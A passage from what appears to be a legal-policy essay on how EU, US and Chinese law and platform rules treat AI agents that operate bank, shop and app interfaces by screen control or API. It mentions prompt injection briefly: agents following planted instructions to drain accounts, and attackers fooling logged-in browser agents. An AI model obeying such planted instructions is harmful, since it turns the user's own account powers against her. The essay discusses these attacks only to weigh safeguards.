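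How the Regulation will apply to AI agents depends partly on who runs them. A company that operates the bakery's agent as a service and starts payments for its customers will probably need authorisation and have to use the API. If the owner runs the agent on her own laptop with her own login, it is much less clear that anyone is providing a payment service, so her contract with the bank may matter more than the Regulation. Even if the same model clicked through the same page in both cases, only the company would clearly break the rule.

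### The American rule and its suspension

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives American consumers a right to their financial data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule to implement it in October 2024. The rule covers banks with at least $850 million in assets and some other firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*. These institutions must give consumers and authorised third parties the past 24 months of transactions, the account's terms and personal account information.

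The rule requires these firms to maintain a "developer interface" for third parties alongside the consumer's website, and to answer at least 99.5% of requests properly each month. They can't charge for access or let a third party log in to the developer interface with the consumer's username and password. The CFPB didn't ban screen scraping of the consumer's pages outright, but it expected third parties to need it less once they had a reliable alternative.

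A fixed minimum is easier to check than the EU's parity requirement, but it can be less demanding. A bank whose website works 99.9% of the time and whose API works 99.6% of the time would probably meet the American minimum but fail the EU's parity requirement.

The American rule is a weaker precedent for agents that act. It lets third parties obtain information, such as an account number, that they could use to start a payment elsewhere, but it doesn't require the bank to accept payment orders through the developer interface. It also protects only individuals, so it wouldn't cover the bakery's business account.

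Kentucky's Forcht Bank and two banking associations challenged the rule in court. In July 2025 the CFPB, by then under new leadership, told the court that it would substantially revise the rule. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* suggests that lobbying by financial technology companies may have contributed to this decision, after some banks announced plans to charge them substantial fees for data if the rule disappeared.

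The CFPB then reopened four issues: who can act as a consumer's representative, whether banks can charge fees, data security, and privacy. The court stayed the compliance dates on 29 October 2025, according to the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*. The first of those dates had been 1 April 2026. When that date passed, Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) described the rule as existing "on paper, but not in practice".

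In January, CU Times' *CFPB Shifts to Full Rulemaking for Section 1033 Rewrite* (2026) reported that the CFPB had chosen to rewrite the rule through a full process with public comment, rather than through the quicker interim final rule it had considered. The CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review in August. Its contents weren't yet public, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026), but PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the CFPB was moving to lift the ban on fees. Experts interviewed for Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) predicted that either banks or financial technology companies would sue, depending on how the new rule treated fees.

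Who counts as a representative could matter more to AI developers than the choice of interface. If the CFPB limited the term to those with a close legal duty to the consumer, such as trustees, a bank might not have to give an agent's developer any data.

### Who decides what an agent can do

A good API fixes several of the worst problems with screen scraping, because it lets the bank identify the caller and lets the customer grant narrow permissions and withdraw them one at a time. The main objection is that the bank decides which commands to offer and how well they work, and it may compete with the companies that use them.

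The EU's new rules leave part of this problem unsolved. Suppose the owner wants her agent to pay each supplier's monthly invoice, whatever the amount, without asking her each time. The Council of the EU text gives such variable recurring payments as an example of a "premium" service, which a bank can offer under a contract and charge for. One of the most useful functions for an agent may therefore fall outside the minimum that banks must provide for free.

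The customer's pages also offer functions that have little to do with reading transactions or making payments, such as disputing a card charge, asking for a larger overdraft or changing an address. The parity requirement doesn't oblige the bank to include all of these in its API. Leaving them out prevents a misled agent from changing the bakery's address, but it can also mean that the owner can't have a competent agent arrange a cheaper overdraft.

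Fees could restrict agents even if the API offered every function. If a bank charged one cent per request, an app that checked the bakery's balance once a day would cost €3.65 a year. An agent that checked every five minutes would cost about €1,051. Banks can fairly argue that heavy users should help pay for the system, but a bank could also set fees high enough to make a rival's service unprofitable.

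The fallback gave banks a reason to keep their APIs working well, because outside companies could otherwise return to the customer's pages. Under the new Regulation, regulators are supposed to apply that pressure, but the obstacles that survived the old ban give reason to doubt that they always will. The fallback, however, never helped with banks that had an exemption. A better compromise might have been to let companies that identify themselves use the customer's pages once an outage had lasted a day or two. This would have kept some pressure on banks without permitting anonymous access.

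Some of the Regulation's protections don't depend on the interface. Customers will be able to limit how much can leave an account in one transaction or in a day. An increase requested online takes effect after four hours by default. An agent that had the owner's login and followed a planted instruction couldn't raise the limit and immediately empty the account, unless the owner had switched off the delay.

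Requiring APIs is easier to justify for banks than for most other businesses. Every bank in the EU has a regulator that can order it to build an API, inspect it and punish obstruction. The mill's online shop has no such regulator and may have no API. If a law barred agents from using customers' screens without requiring businesses to provide an alternative, the mill could exclude the bakery's agent by not building an API. The proposed US AI AGENT Act would require only certain large platforms to provide access. Disputes over shopping agents have already arisen on sites that have no duty like the banks'.

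## AI agents that operate other companies' websites and apps

Few websites and apps outside banking have to offer an API, so an online shop can shut agents out altogether by refusing those that work through its screen. Amazon has gone to court to keep one such agent out, and large Chinese apps have blocked another. A bill in the US Senate would require the biggest platforms to admit agents through an interface built for agents.

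### How Perplexity's agent shops on Amazon

Perplexity, an American AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer, as Google Chrome does, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. Suppose the bakery's owner logs in to Amazon in Comet and asks the Assistant to buy twelve baking trays. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as to click a button. The Assistant clicks the button in the owner's browser, and the browser sends Amazon the same request as if she had clicked it herself.

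Perplexity's servers therefore receive pictures of the owner's Amazon pages and direct the clicks, but on this account they never connect to Amazon.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products couldn't use Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. The two companies mainly disagreed about the "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Amazon wanted a string that revealed when the Assistant was active, so that Amazon could block it. Perplexity chose not to send one. The companies also dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

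Banks in the EU can also identify outside software, but they generally have to give it access if it belongs to an authorised company. Amazon has no such duty, so it can use an agent's identification to block it. A law that required agents to identify themselves, without requiring platforms to give them access, would make it easier for platforms to block them.

### The injunction and the appeal

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. For the CFAA claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and obtained information from it. Amazon also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

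In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies until the case is over. She had indicated that the decision was close, but she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data obtained there. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

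On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote for a unanimous panel that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. Perplexity's own servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the remaining question was whether Perplexity had gained access through the Assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the panel regarded the Assistant as a tool. It concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the tool's help, and that Perplexity had not accessed them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

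Amazon had argued that the Assistant acts autonomously and that its actions are those of the company whose servers direct it. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that Amazon said those servers were not passive. The argument is serious because a hacker can break into one computer by sending commands to software on another, so calling software a tool doesn't settle who is using it. The panel left the argument open by declining to decide whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the Assistant enough to gain entry itself.

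Two older cases gave the panel only limited help. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable under the CFAA. Power ran a website that combined people's contacts from several social networks, and it kept causing messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. But the court assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and focused on whether it had permission. In 2022 a trial court found no unlawful access by a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to its users. The Assistant goes further by actively navigating the site.

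The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve real ambiguities in it in the defendant's favor. The panel also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make customers criminals for helping Perplexity shop on their behalf. The California law is arguably broader, since it covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed, but the panel reached the same result under it.

The panel paid close attention to how the equipment worked, as Justice Scalia did in his dissent on Aereo's television service. Its reasoning depended on which computer contacted Amazon and who directed it, and hardly at all on the action interface. The same reasoning would probably have applied if the Assistant had sent commands to an Amazon API from the owner's computer, using her login.

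### What Amazon can still do

The ruling covers only the meaning of "access" in these two laws, based on the evidence filed so far. Smith stressed that the panel was not creating a legal regime for AI agents and had not decided whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as in tort. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with its own customers.

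Amazon asked the court to reconsider in August (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The lawsuit continues in the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of falsely telling the Ninth Circuit that its servers did not contact Amazon's. If Amazon can prove that they did, it will remove one of the factual grounds for the August ruling.

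An agent that runs on its developer's servers might also be treated differently, though this is an inference and the Ninth Circuit didn't decide the question. Suppose the owner uses a service that opens a browser in the developer's data centre, logs in to Amazon with her password and buys the trays. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court found the user had accessed Amazon because her browser sent the requests and Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. With the data-centre service, the developer's machine would send every request to Amazon, so *Power Ventures* would be a closer precedent, particularly if Amazon had told the developer to stop.

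The developer would still have a reasonable defence. The owner chose the trays and asked for the purchase, and a ruling against the developer could expose her to the same criminal liability that worried the panel. But the developer's legal risk would probably be higher than Perplexity's. The same model could click the same buttons in both cases, so the legal difference would come from where the browser ran. Developers would have a reason to run agents on users' own computers. This can prevent the developer from receiving a password, but it may also put the agent in a browser where the owner is logged in to her bank.

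Amazon can also block agents without suing anyone. In September it began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Constantin notes that Amazon was now relying on contract law rather than hacking law. The Ninth Circuit's ruling protects Perplexity from one kind of claim on one set of facts. It doesn't give agents a right to use Amazon's store, and it doesn't require Amazon to build an API.

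### A separate entrance for agents

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create such a right on the largest platforms. Warner published a discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), in June and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The introduced bill seems to follow the draft closely, though individual clauses may have changed. The official U.S. Senate record shows the same length, 25 pages, and the same references to existing statutes. The bill's main provisions, as described by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), also match the draft's.

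The June draft applies to consumer services with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. These can be shops, social networks, financial services or AI services, so the developer of a popular chatbot might have to give other companies' agents access to it. The draft would not cover the mill's online shop, which has far too few customers.

A covered platform must maintain interfaces through which a user can let an agent manage purchases, posts, other online interactions and account settings "on the same terms as a user". This goes further than the EU's minimum for banks, which covers little beyond payments and account data. If the bakery's owner can return a tray or change her delivery address on a covered marketplace, her agent should be able to do both through the interface.

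Other clauses weaken the promise of equal terms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can narrow the scope of delegated access in particular commercial settings because of risks to privacy, money or personal safety. Platforms can also set thresholds for the number and type of requests and charge for anything above them, whereas a human shopper normally pays nothing to load another page. The fee must be reasonably proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, and an agent's provider can ask the FTC to review it.

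Providers must register with the FTC before their agents use the interface, and the FTC can let them do so by self-attestation. Agents must protect users' data, follow users' instructions, avoid foreseeable harm to users and keep records of their own actions. Providers can't use the data for advertising, and users can't waive these protections. The FTC can remove providers that break the rules.

The draft also treats a user who runs her own agent as a provider. If the bakery's owner wrote a small shopping agent for herself, she would have to register it and would owe herself the same duties a commercial provider owes its users. That is a lot of procedure for an agent that serves only her.

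A platform may refuse an agent whose provider hasn't registered, one that repeatedly facilitates fraud, or one whose user has withdrawn consent. It must set privacy and security standards where these are reasonably necessary to address a threat, and file them with the FTC, which publishes them. If it rejects an agent under those standards, it must give the provider its reasons and report the refusal to the FTC. The provider gets time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days, but the platform can keep the agent out in the meantime. On appeal, the FTC can restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's own information didn't support it, though a small developer could lose many customers before winning.

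The draft is unclear on whether a platform that has built the interface may ban screen control. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and deal with the platform as if they were the user. Under the bill, agents would enter through a separate "door". A platform could therefore offer the interface and forbid all other access by agents in its terms of service. If the interface lacked a function that the website had, a registered provider might invoke another clause, which prohibits changes to interfaces or terms that unreasonably undermine authorised agents' access. Comet, as the Ninth Circuit described it, would remain outside the bill's system unless Perplexity chose to join.

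The deadlines are also poorly coordinated. Platforms have to publish documentation for their interfaces within 120 days of enactment, but NIST has 180 days to identify or write the technical standards. A platform could document its interface and then need to rebuild it to meet the standards.

The bill leaves a larger gap on losses. If a registered agent misreads an instruction and buys 1,200 trays, the bill doesn't settle whether the owner, seller, platform or developer pays, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. It sets up a group of government agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from fraud, misuse and honest mistakes, but mentions only harm to businesses and the government.

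Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* compares the bill's approach with the Carterfone decision of 1968, in which American regulators made AT&T, the telephone monopoly, let customers attach other companies' devices to its network. AT&T then required many of those devices to connect through a protective unit that it supplied and charged for. It said the unit protected the network, while rival manufacturers saw an unnecessary cost. In the 1970s regulators replaced this requirement with a system in which manufacturers registered equipment that met technical standards. Warner's bill would start with registration but leave the platforms in charge of building the connection.

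### The Doubao phone

In China, the dispute over screen control began with a phone assistant that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released in preview on 1 December 2025. The assistant was based on ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, and came built into the Nubia M153, a prototype phone made by ZTE. A user could ask for the best price on a coffee machine, and the assistant would open several shopping apps, compare the offers and prepare an order for the user to pay.

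Android normally prevents one app from pressing buttons in another. Only software approved by the phone's manufacturer can get the permission to do this, which is called INJECT_EVENTS. Because ZTE, the manufacturer, cooperated, ByteDance's assistant could operate other companies' apps without their help. ByteDance said that users had to authorise this first.

Within two days, WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, had logged some users out or was blocking them from logging in. Tencent said it had done nothing special and that its existing security measures might have been triggered. ByteDance switched off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat on 3 December. Users reported similar trouble with Taobao and Alipay, the main shopping and payment apps of Alibaba and its affiliates, and with some banks' apps. On 5 December ByteDance announced that the assistant would stop operating financial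 apps and some games, and would no longer collect the rewards apps give people for being active.

The assistant's powerful permission didn't guarantee it access. Although the phone's manufacturer controlled the screen, Tencent controlled the accounts and servers, so it could refuse service to a phone whose behaviour looked suspicious. Amazon can also refuse service to a browser that behaves suspiciously.

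AI assistants built without the device manufacturer's cooperation often use Android's accessibility service. Screen readers use this service to find an app's buttons, read their labels aloud and press them for people who can't. Any app can ask the user to switch it on, and can then read and operate much of what is on the screen. This access is useful to AI agents, but malware that steals from bank accounts also often persuades people to grant it.

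An app's developer could try to stop agents by hiding its buttons from the accessibility service, but that would also make the app useless to many blind people. Newer versions of Android let developers mark just the sensitive parts of the screen, so that only apps declared as accessibility tools can read or operate them. This protects a payment button without hiding it from a screen reader, as long as the declarations are honest.

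### Permission from the user and the app

Many Chinese lawyers and companies argue that an agent should have dual permission, meaning the consent of both the user and the operator of the app it acts on. Judge Chesney came close to this principle in March when she distinguished the customer's permission from Amazon's.

In China the idea goes back at least to a 2016 judgment by the Beijing Intellectual Property Court. Maimai, a professional networking app, had used the API of Weibo, a social network, to collect information about Weibo's users beyond what Weibo allowed. The court held that Maimai needed permission from both Weibo and the users. Since Maimai had used an API, the principle didn't begin as a rule about software that operates an app through its screen.

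Requiring permission from both the user and the app's operator would affect agents that use APIs very differently from agents that click through an app's screens. An operator consents to an agent's use of its API by issuing a token, which records what the agent may do. Clicking through an app involves no such step, so the agent's developer has to ask for permission separately, and the operator can ignore the request. The requirement could therefore move almost all agents to APIs, or keep them out of apps that have no API, even if it never mentioned screens.

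Chinese industry bodies have begun to write the principle into group standards, which associations adopt and companies follow voluntarily. In 2025, Guangdong's standardisation association published one on how agents carry out tasks. According to Chinese press coverage, the standard says that agents should have both permissions and that developers should not use accessibility services to operate other companies' apps. A group standard isn't law, but Chinese courts can consult industry norms when deciding whether a company has competed unfairly.

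China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, revised in 2025, could support either side. It bars companies from getting around technical protections to obtain another company's data, and Tencent could cite this rule against an agent that disguised itself as a person. It also bars companies from maliciously making their services incompatible with a competitor's legitimate product, and ByteDance could cite that rule against a block on its agent. The outcome would probably depend on whether the block had a real security purpose and was no broader than that purpose required.

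Requiring the operator's consent is easiest to justify when an app displays other people's information. If the bakery's owner lets an agent read her WeChat messages, the agent also sees what her friends wrote, and they never agreed to that. But permission from Tencent, WeChat's operator, wouldn't mean they had agreed. A rule against storing or reusing the messages would protect the friends more directly.

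The requirement is harder to justify when an agent's owner only wants to compare the price of flour in two shopping apps. She can already open both herself and write down the prices. If each shop can veto her agent, the shop with the higher price has more reason to do so.

### Google Play's private rule

App stores can regulate interfaces without new legislation. Google tightened its Play Store policy in late 2025 to stop apps from using Android's accessibility service to initiate, plan and carry out actions autonomously. The policy makes allowances for apps whose main purpose is to help people with disabilities. An app that presses the same button every morning because its user set that rule also seems to fall outside the ban, since it does no planning.

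Google's rule on the accessibility service is specific to one interface and adds a test of autonomy. Google can apply it fairly easily, because an app must declare that it uses the service and reviewers can check what the app does with it. Google can also remove an app within days, while a regulator might need months to investigate.

Like other proxies, the rule covers some harmless agents and misses some harmful ones, such as an agent that empties a shopping account through a desktop browser. The rule also wouldn't have kept the Doubao assistant out of WeChat, because that assistant used a manufacturer's permission and phones sold in mainland China generally don't have the Play Store.

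Google has a good security reason for the ban, because criminals often abuse the accessibility service. But it also competes with the developers it restricts, and because it controls Android, it can give its own assistant, Gemini, ways of operating apps that it denies to others. Android's AppFunctions feature lets apps publish commands for assistants to call. This gives developers a safer alternative to screen control, but only for apps whose owners choose to publish commands, and on conditions that Google sets.

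A private rule like this can affect more agents than many statutes do. But a developer that Google rejects has none of the protections in Warner's draft, such as a public report of each refusal and an appeal to a government agency.

### When a refusal is reasonable

These rules differ most in what a platform owes an agent that it turns away.

| Rule | Can the platform refuse screen control? | Must it offer an API? |
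|---|---|---|
| EU's new payment rules | Yes, for companies that provide payment services | Yes, with few exceptions |
| US access law after the Ninth Circuit's ruling | It can block agents or rely on its terms, but the CFAA probably doesn't reach agents like Comet | No |
| AI AGENT Act, June draft | Unclear | Yes, if it has more than 50 million US users |
| Dual permission | Yes | No |

Platforms have good reasons to worry about agents that log in as customers, because an attacker who misleads such an agent gains all the customer's powers. Shops and banks also look for signs of automation because thieves use programs to try stolen passwords. If millions of honest customers start using programs too, platforms will have to either let more suspicious logins through or lock out more customers. A required interface also has risks. Davis Wright Tremaine says mandatory access might give attackers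 more ways into a platform.

Amazon's evidence for these dangers was thin. Its expert described security problems with Comet, but Perplexity replied that the expert hadn't been able to reproduce them fully and that it had dealt with any such risks. Only one of his examples involved a shopping site, which wasn't Amazon. Smith accepted that the Assistant might introduce some risk but didn't think the potential harm favoured an injunction. But he was judging one set of documents, and in tests of other browser agents, persistent attackers have often succeeded.

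Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see passwords or payment details because it uses them from secure storage without reading them. Both accounts could be true, since a service can store a password without giving its model access to it. Customers would still have to trust Meta to keep the storage secure.

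Amazon also argues that a company offering to buy things from other businesses should operate openly and respect their decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. This comparison works fairly well for a service that presents itself as a place to shop and earns money from each order, but less well for a browser that helps an existing Amazon customer use her own account. Perplexity instead compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card number at the checkout. Unlike Safari, however, the Assistant can also choose the product.

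Perplexity's main reply, made to the Ninth Circuit, is that Amazon is trying to stifle competition so that it can promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon launched its own shopping agents in 2025. Amazon complains that outside agents bypass its personalised pages and ignore customers' shopping history, but a customer may have chosen an agent for that reason. The panel called the supposed damage to the shopping experience abstract and thought an injunction would impair consumer choice.

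Similar incentives exist in China. In January 2026 Alibaba connected its Qwen assistant to Taobao and Alipay, so its own agent could shop in apps that had blocked ByteDance's. Security may still have been a reason for the earlier blocks, because Alibaba can test its own agent and limit what it does, which it couldn't do with a competitor's. But a regulator should ask whether an outside agent that met the same conditions would get the same access.

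Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature, which it began testing in 2025, buys goods for customers from other companies' websites. In early 2026, some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Amazon lets retailers opt out, which is consistent with its view that a business may refuse such agents, but these retailers wanted Amazon to get their permission first.

Criminal law is a poor way to settle this conflict. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the access laws. Under that reading, using an agent over a shop's objection could have been a federal crime, even if the customer was allowed to do everything the agent did. Contract law has milder penalties, but it lets a dominant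 platform write the terms, and few customers can negotiate with Amazon.

Most of the security concerns support conditions on access more strongly than a complete ban. A shop could require agents to identify themselves, ask the customer to confirm each purchase on her phone, and suspend an agent that attackers have fooled. These conditions would work both for agents that click and for agents that call an API. A shop has a much better case for refusing screen control if it offers an API with the same functions at a reasonable price, because the customer can still use her agent. Without that alternative, refusing screen control also prevents her from using an agent there.

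## Agents that use several interfaces, and the problem of definition

A law or a shop can treat screen control separately only if someone can tell which agents use it. That was fairly easy when developers built each agent around a fixed set of API calls. Arunkumar and colleagues describe a shift from those agents to ones that write code, connect to tools through shared standards and operate computers directly. Many current agents can do all of these and choose between them at each step, so an agent can move in and out of a legal category during a single job.

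### How agents mix interfaces

*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software, developed mainly at Microsoft Research, that gives a model three ways to operate a desktop computer. The model can run code, or it can look at screenshots and use the mouse and keyboard. It can also use the accessibility data that screen readers rely on, which lets it press a "Confirm" button by name without a screenshot.

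In the study, four models used the same software very differently. Excluding code, GPT-5.4 used accessibility data for 80% of its calls to the desktop tools, while Claude Opus 5.5 used screenshots, mouse and keyboard for 94%. A statute that defined screen control as looking at images of a screen and moving a mouse would cover most of Claude's desktop work but little of GPT-5.4's, even when both models pressed the same button.

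An agent can also use one interface through another. The bakery's agent could write a program that opens a browser and clicks through the bank's website, which is both code execution and screen control. A developer could wrap those clicks in a command called "pay supplier". The agent would then send what looks like an API request, and other software would do the clicking. If the maker of the bakery's robot arm offers an API, the agent uses both an API and robotic control when it posts the cheque.

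Tool standards such as MCP can hide these differences even from the model, which receives a tool's name, description and result. The tool's developer can replace clicks with a bank API without changing any of these. In Wang and colleagues' software, mouse clicks and accessibility commands both reach the computer as MCP tool calls.

A statute could classify an agent's action by its first step alone or its last step alone. If it used the first step, clicks wrapped in an API would count as an API call. If it used the last, nearly all online payments would look alike, because a click on the bank's page also ends as a request from a browser to the bank's server.

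Testing an agent in advance doesn't settle which category it belongs to either. Kaptein and colleagues point out that the same agent can take different steps on different runs of the same task. A developer knows which interfaces an agent has but often can't predict which one it will use when it handles next month's invoice.

Developers have good reasons to keep mixing interfaces. *HybridCUA* (2026), which has the cleanest comparison, trained the same base model with and without a command line, using comparable examples and identical practice tasks. Adding the command line raised accuracy from 50.4% to 53.6% and cut average steps from 22.1 to 14.0. *UltraCUA* (2025) found similar gains from adding programmed tools to screen control, from 23.4% to 27.0% for a small model and from 44.0% to 48.2% for a larger system.

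*CUA-Master* (2026) reports a much bigger difference. Its agent scored 43.9 on the WeaveBench test when it could mix interfaces, 11.5 with only the command line and 6.6 with only the screen. But WeaveBench is designed for agents with several interfaces, so an agent restricted to one was likely to do badly.

Combining interfaces doesn't help every agent. In *MCPWorld*, adding MCP tools lowered the success rate on tasks that took five to ten steps on screen. *ToolCUA* (2026) found that some models called tools often and completed fewer tasks, while others almost never used a tool even when it would have been quicker. But these are problems with how models choose between interfaces, and developers can train them to choose better. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that switches between commands and clicks within a task and completed 79.5% of the tasks in an updated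 version of OSWorld.

### Facebook's login alerts and the autodialer

A definition based on equipment has already caused trouble in American law on unwanted phone calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls from an "automatic telephone dialing system", usually called an autodialer. The Act defines this as equipment that can "store or produce" phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them.

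Facebook sent automatic text messages to warn users of logins to their accounts from new devices. Noah Duguid received these warnings although he had never had a Facebook account, and he couldn't make them stop. Facebook's software took his number from a database rather than generating it. Duguid argued that the words about a number generator applied only to "produce", so equipment that stored numbers and dialled them automatically met the definition.

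In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument and held that the equipment must use a number generator either to store the numbers or to produce them. Duguid's reading would have made virtually every modern mobile phone an autodialer. Congress had also been worried about particular harms, such as machines that dialled emergency lines at random or tied up all of a business's consecutively numbered lines. Duguid objected that number generators were a "senescent technology", soon to be out of date. The Court replied that it couldn't rewrite the Act to modernise it.

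The ruling quickly affected lawsuits. A Michigan judge dismissed a case against the lender Ally Financial, which had used an automatic dialling system to call the relatives and acquaintances of people behind on their loans, according to Linklaters' *TCPA class action dismissed based on SCOTUS' narrowed definition of ATDS*. The law firm Benesch says autodialer cases, once the main type under the Act, have since "dropped off significantly". Duguid's lawyer, Sergei Lemberg, told reporters that anyone could now avoid liability by using technology like Facebook's (VOA).

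This is better evidence of a gap in the law than of deliberate evasion. Nothing in the case suggests that Facebook designed its alerts to escape the Act, and a fall in lawsuits doesn't prove that other companies changed their equipment. But Lemberg was right that they could do so. A company that calls from a stored list without an autodialer can annoy people just as much as one that dials random numbers. A law on agents that "process screenshots" would leave a similar gap for agents that use accessibility data, and a court might be just as unwilling to fill it.

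### The same Act's broader words

The Act separately restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", but defines neither term. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, confirmed that this restriction covers AI-generated voices. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) explains that such a voice is artificial because no person is speaking. Callers who use one therefore need prior consent, except in an emergency or when an exemption applies.

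The wording lasted because it describes the sound on the line without specifying how the equipment makes it. The rule still depends on the means of delivery, since a person can read out the same script without breaking it. But a caller can't avoid the rule by replacing a tape recorder with a language model.

Adding a person to the call doesn't exempt it from the rule either. The FCC relied on its earlier ruling that the rule covers "soundboard" calls, in which a live operator listens and chooses recorded clips to play.

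Broad wording also leaves some cases out. The rule on voices wouldn't have helped Duguid, because he received texts. WilmerHale (2024) recounts that after he lost, plaintiffs in another case argued that "voice" could mean any medium of expression, but the Ninth Circuit held in 2023 that it means audible sound. In January 2026 the same court held that the rule doesn't cover a video that comes with a text message and plays only if the recipient starts it (Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026)). Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit has also held that "telephone call" doesn't include text messages, because in 1991 people used the phrase for spoken calls.

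The FCC's view that AI voices are "artificial" is also less secure than it was in 2024. The Supreme Court decided in 2025 that federal trial courts don't have to follow the agency's interpretation of the Act. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke expects challenges, since it is debatable whether a generated copy of a real person's voice is "artificial". According to TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025), there is no viable argument that it isn't. I expect most judges to agree with TCPAWorld on the word's ordinary meaning.

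The FCC can also narrow the rule by granting exceptions. In October 2026 it was considering a request to let political groups use artificial voices in unsolicited calls to mobile phones (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*).

### One thousand agents and one duty

Suppose a country has 1,000 agents, of which 600 operate screens and 400 call APIs. Sixty of the screen agents and 20 of the API agents can make irreversible payments. The legislature wants agents with this power to be audited every year. Because 10% of screen agents have it and only 5% of API agents do, the legislature requires audits for all screen agents and no API agents.

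| Duty applies to | Agents covered | Agents with the payment power that it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Screen agents | 600 | 60 of 80 |
| Screen agents, after 300 switch to APIs | 300 | 30 of 80 |
| Agents with the payment power | 80 | 80 of 80 |

At first the law covers three quarters of the agents that can make such payments, but it also requires audits of 540 agents that can't. Then the developers of 300 screen agents, 30 of which can make such payments, switch them to APIs to avoid the audit. The law now covers only 37.5% of the agents that can make these payments. The regulator might not notice, because the share of audited agents that can make them is still one in ten.

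Switching can reduce the risk, since the 30 agents may now use bank tokens with low spending limits. But if the tokens allow any payment, the developers have avoided the audit without reducing the risk.

Switching interfaces also doesn't necessarily make an agent much worse. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 66.1% on OSWorld without screenshots and mouse control and 65.6% with them, a difference within the normal variation between runs. It needed about 12% more steps without them. This is one model on one test, and an agent would struggle more with a program that has no API and poor accessibility data. Still, a developer facing a costly audit might accept a slightly slower agent to avoid it.

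A duty that applies to any agent able to make payments covers the same 80 agents before and after the switch, but finding them is difficult. The easiest method is to check what each agent can use. An agent with no bank login, card details or payment token normally can't pay anyone. Permission checks are less reliable for agents that execute code, because such an agent might find a password stored on the computer or write its own payment tool. Someone would have to test those agents with a dummy account.

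Wang and colleagues weren't testing payments, but their costs allow a rough estimate of the price. They spent an average of $10.03 per long desktop task with GPT-6 Astra and $22.67 with Claude Opus 5. If a payment test needed 20 such tasks, it would cost roughly $200 to $450 per agent, or $200,000 to $450,000 for all 1,000, excluding staff. If permission checks settled the question for 900 agents, testing the other 100 would cost $20,000 to $45,000.

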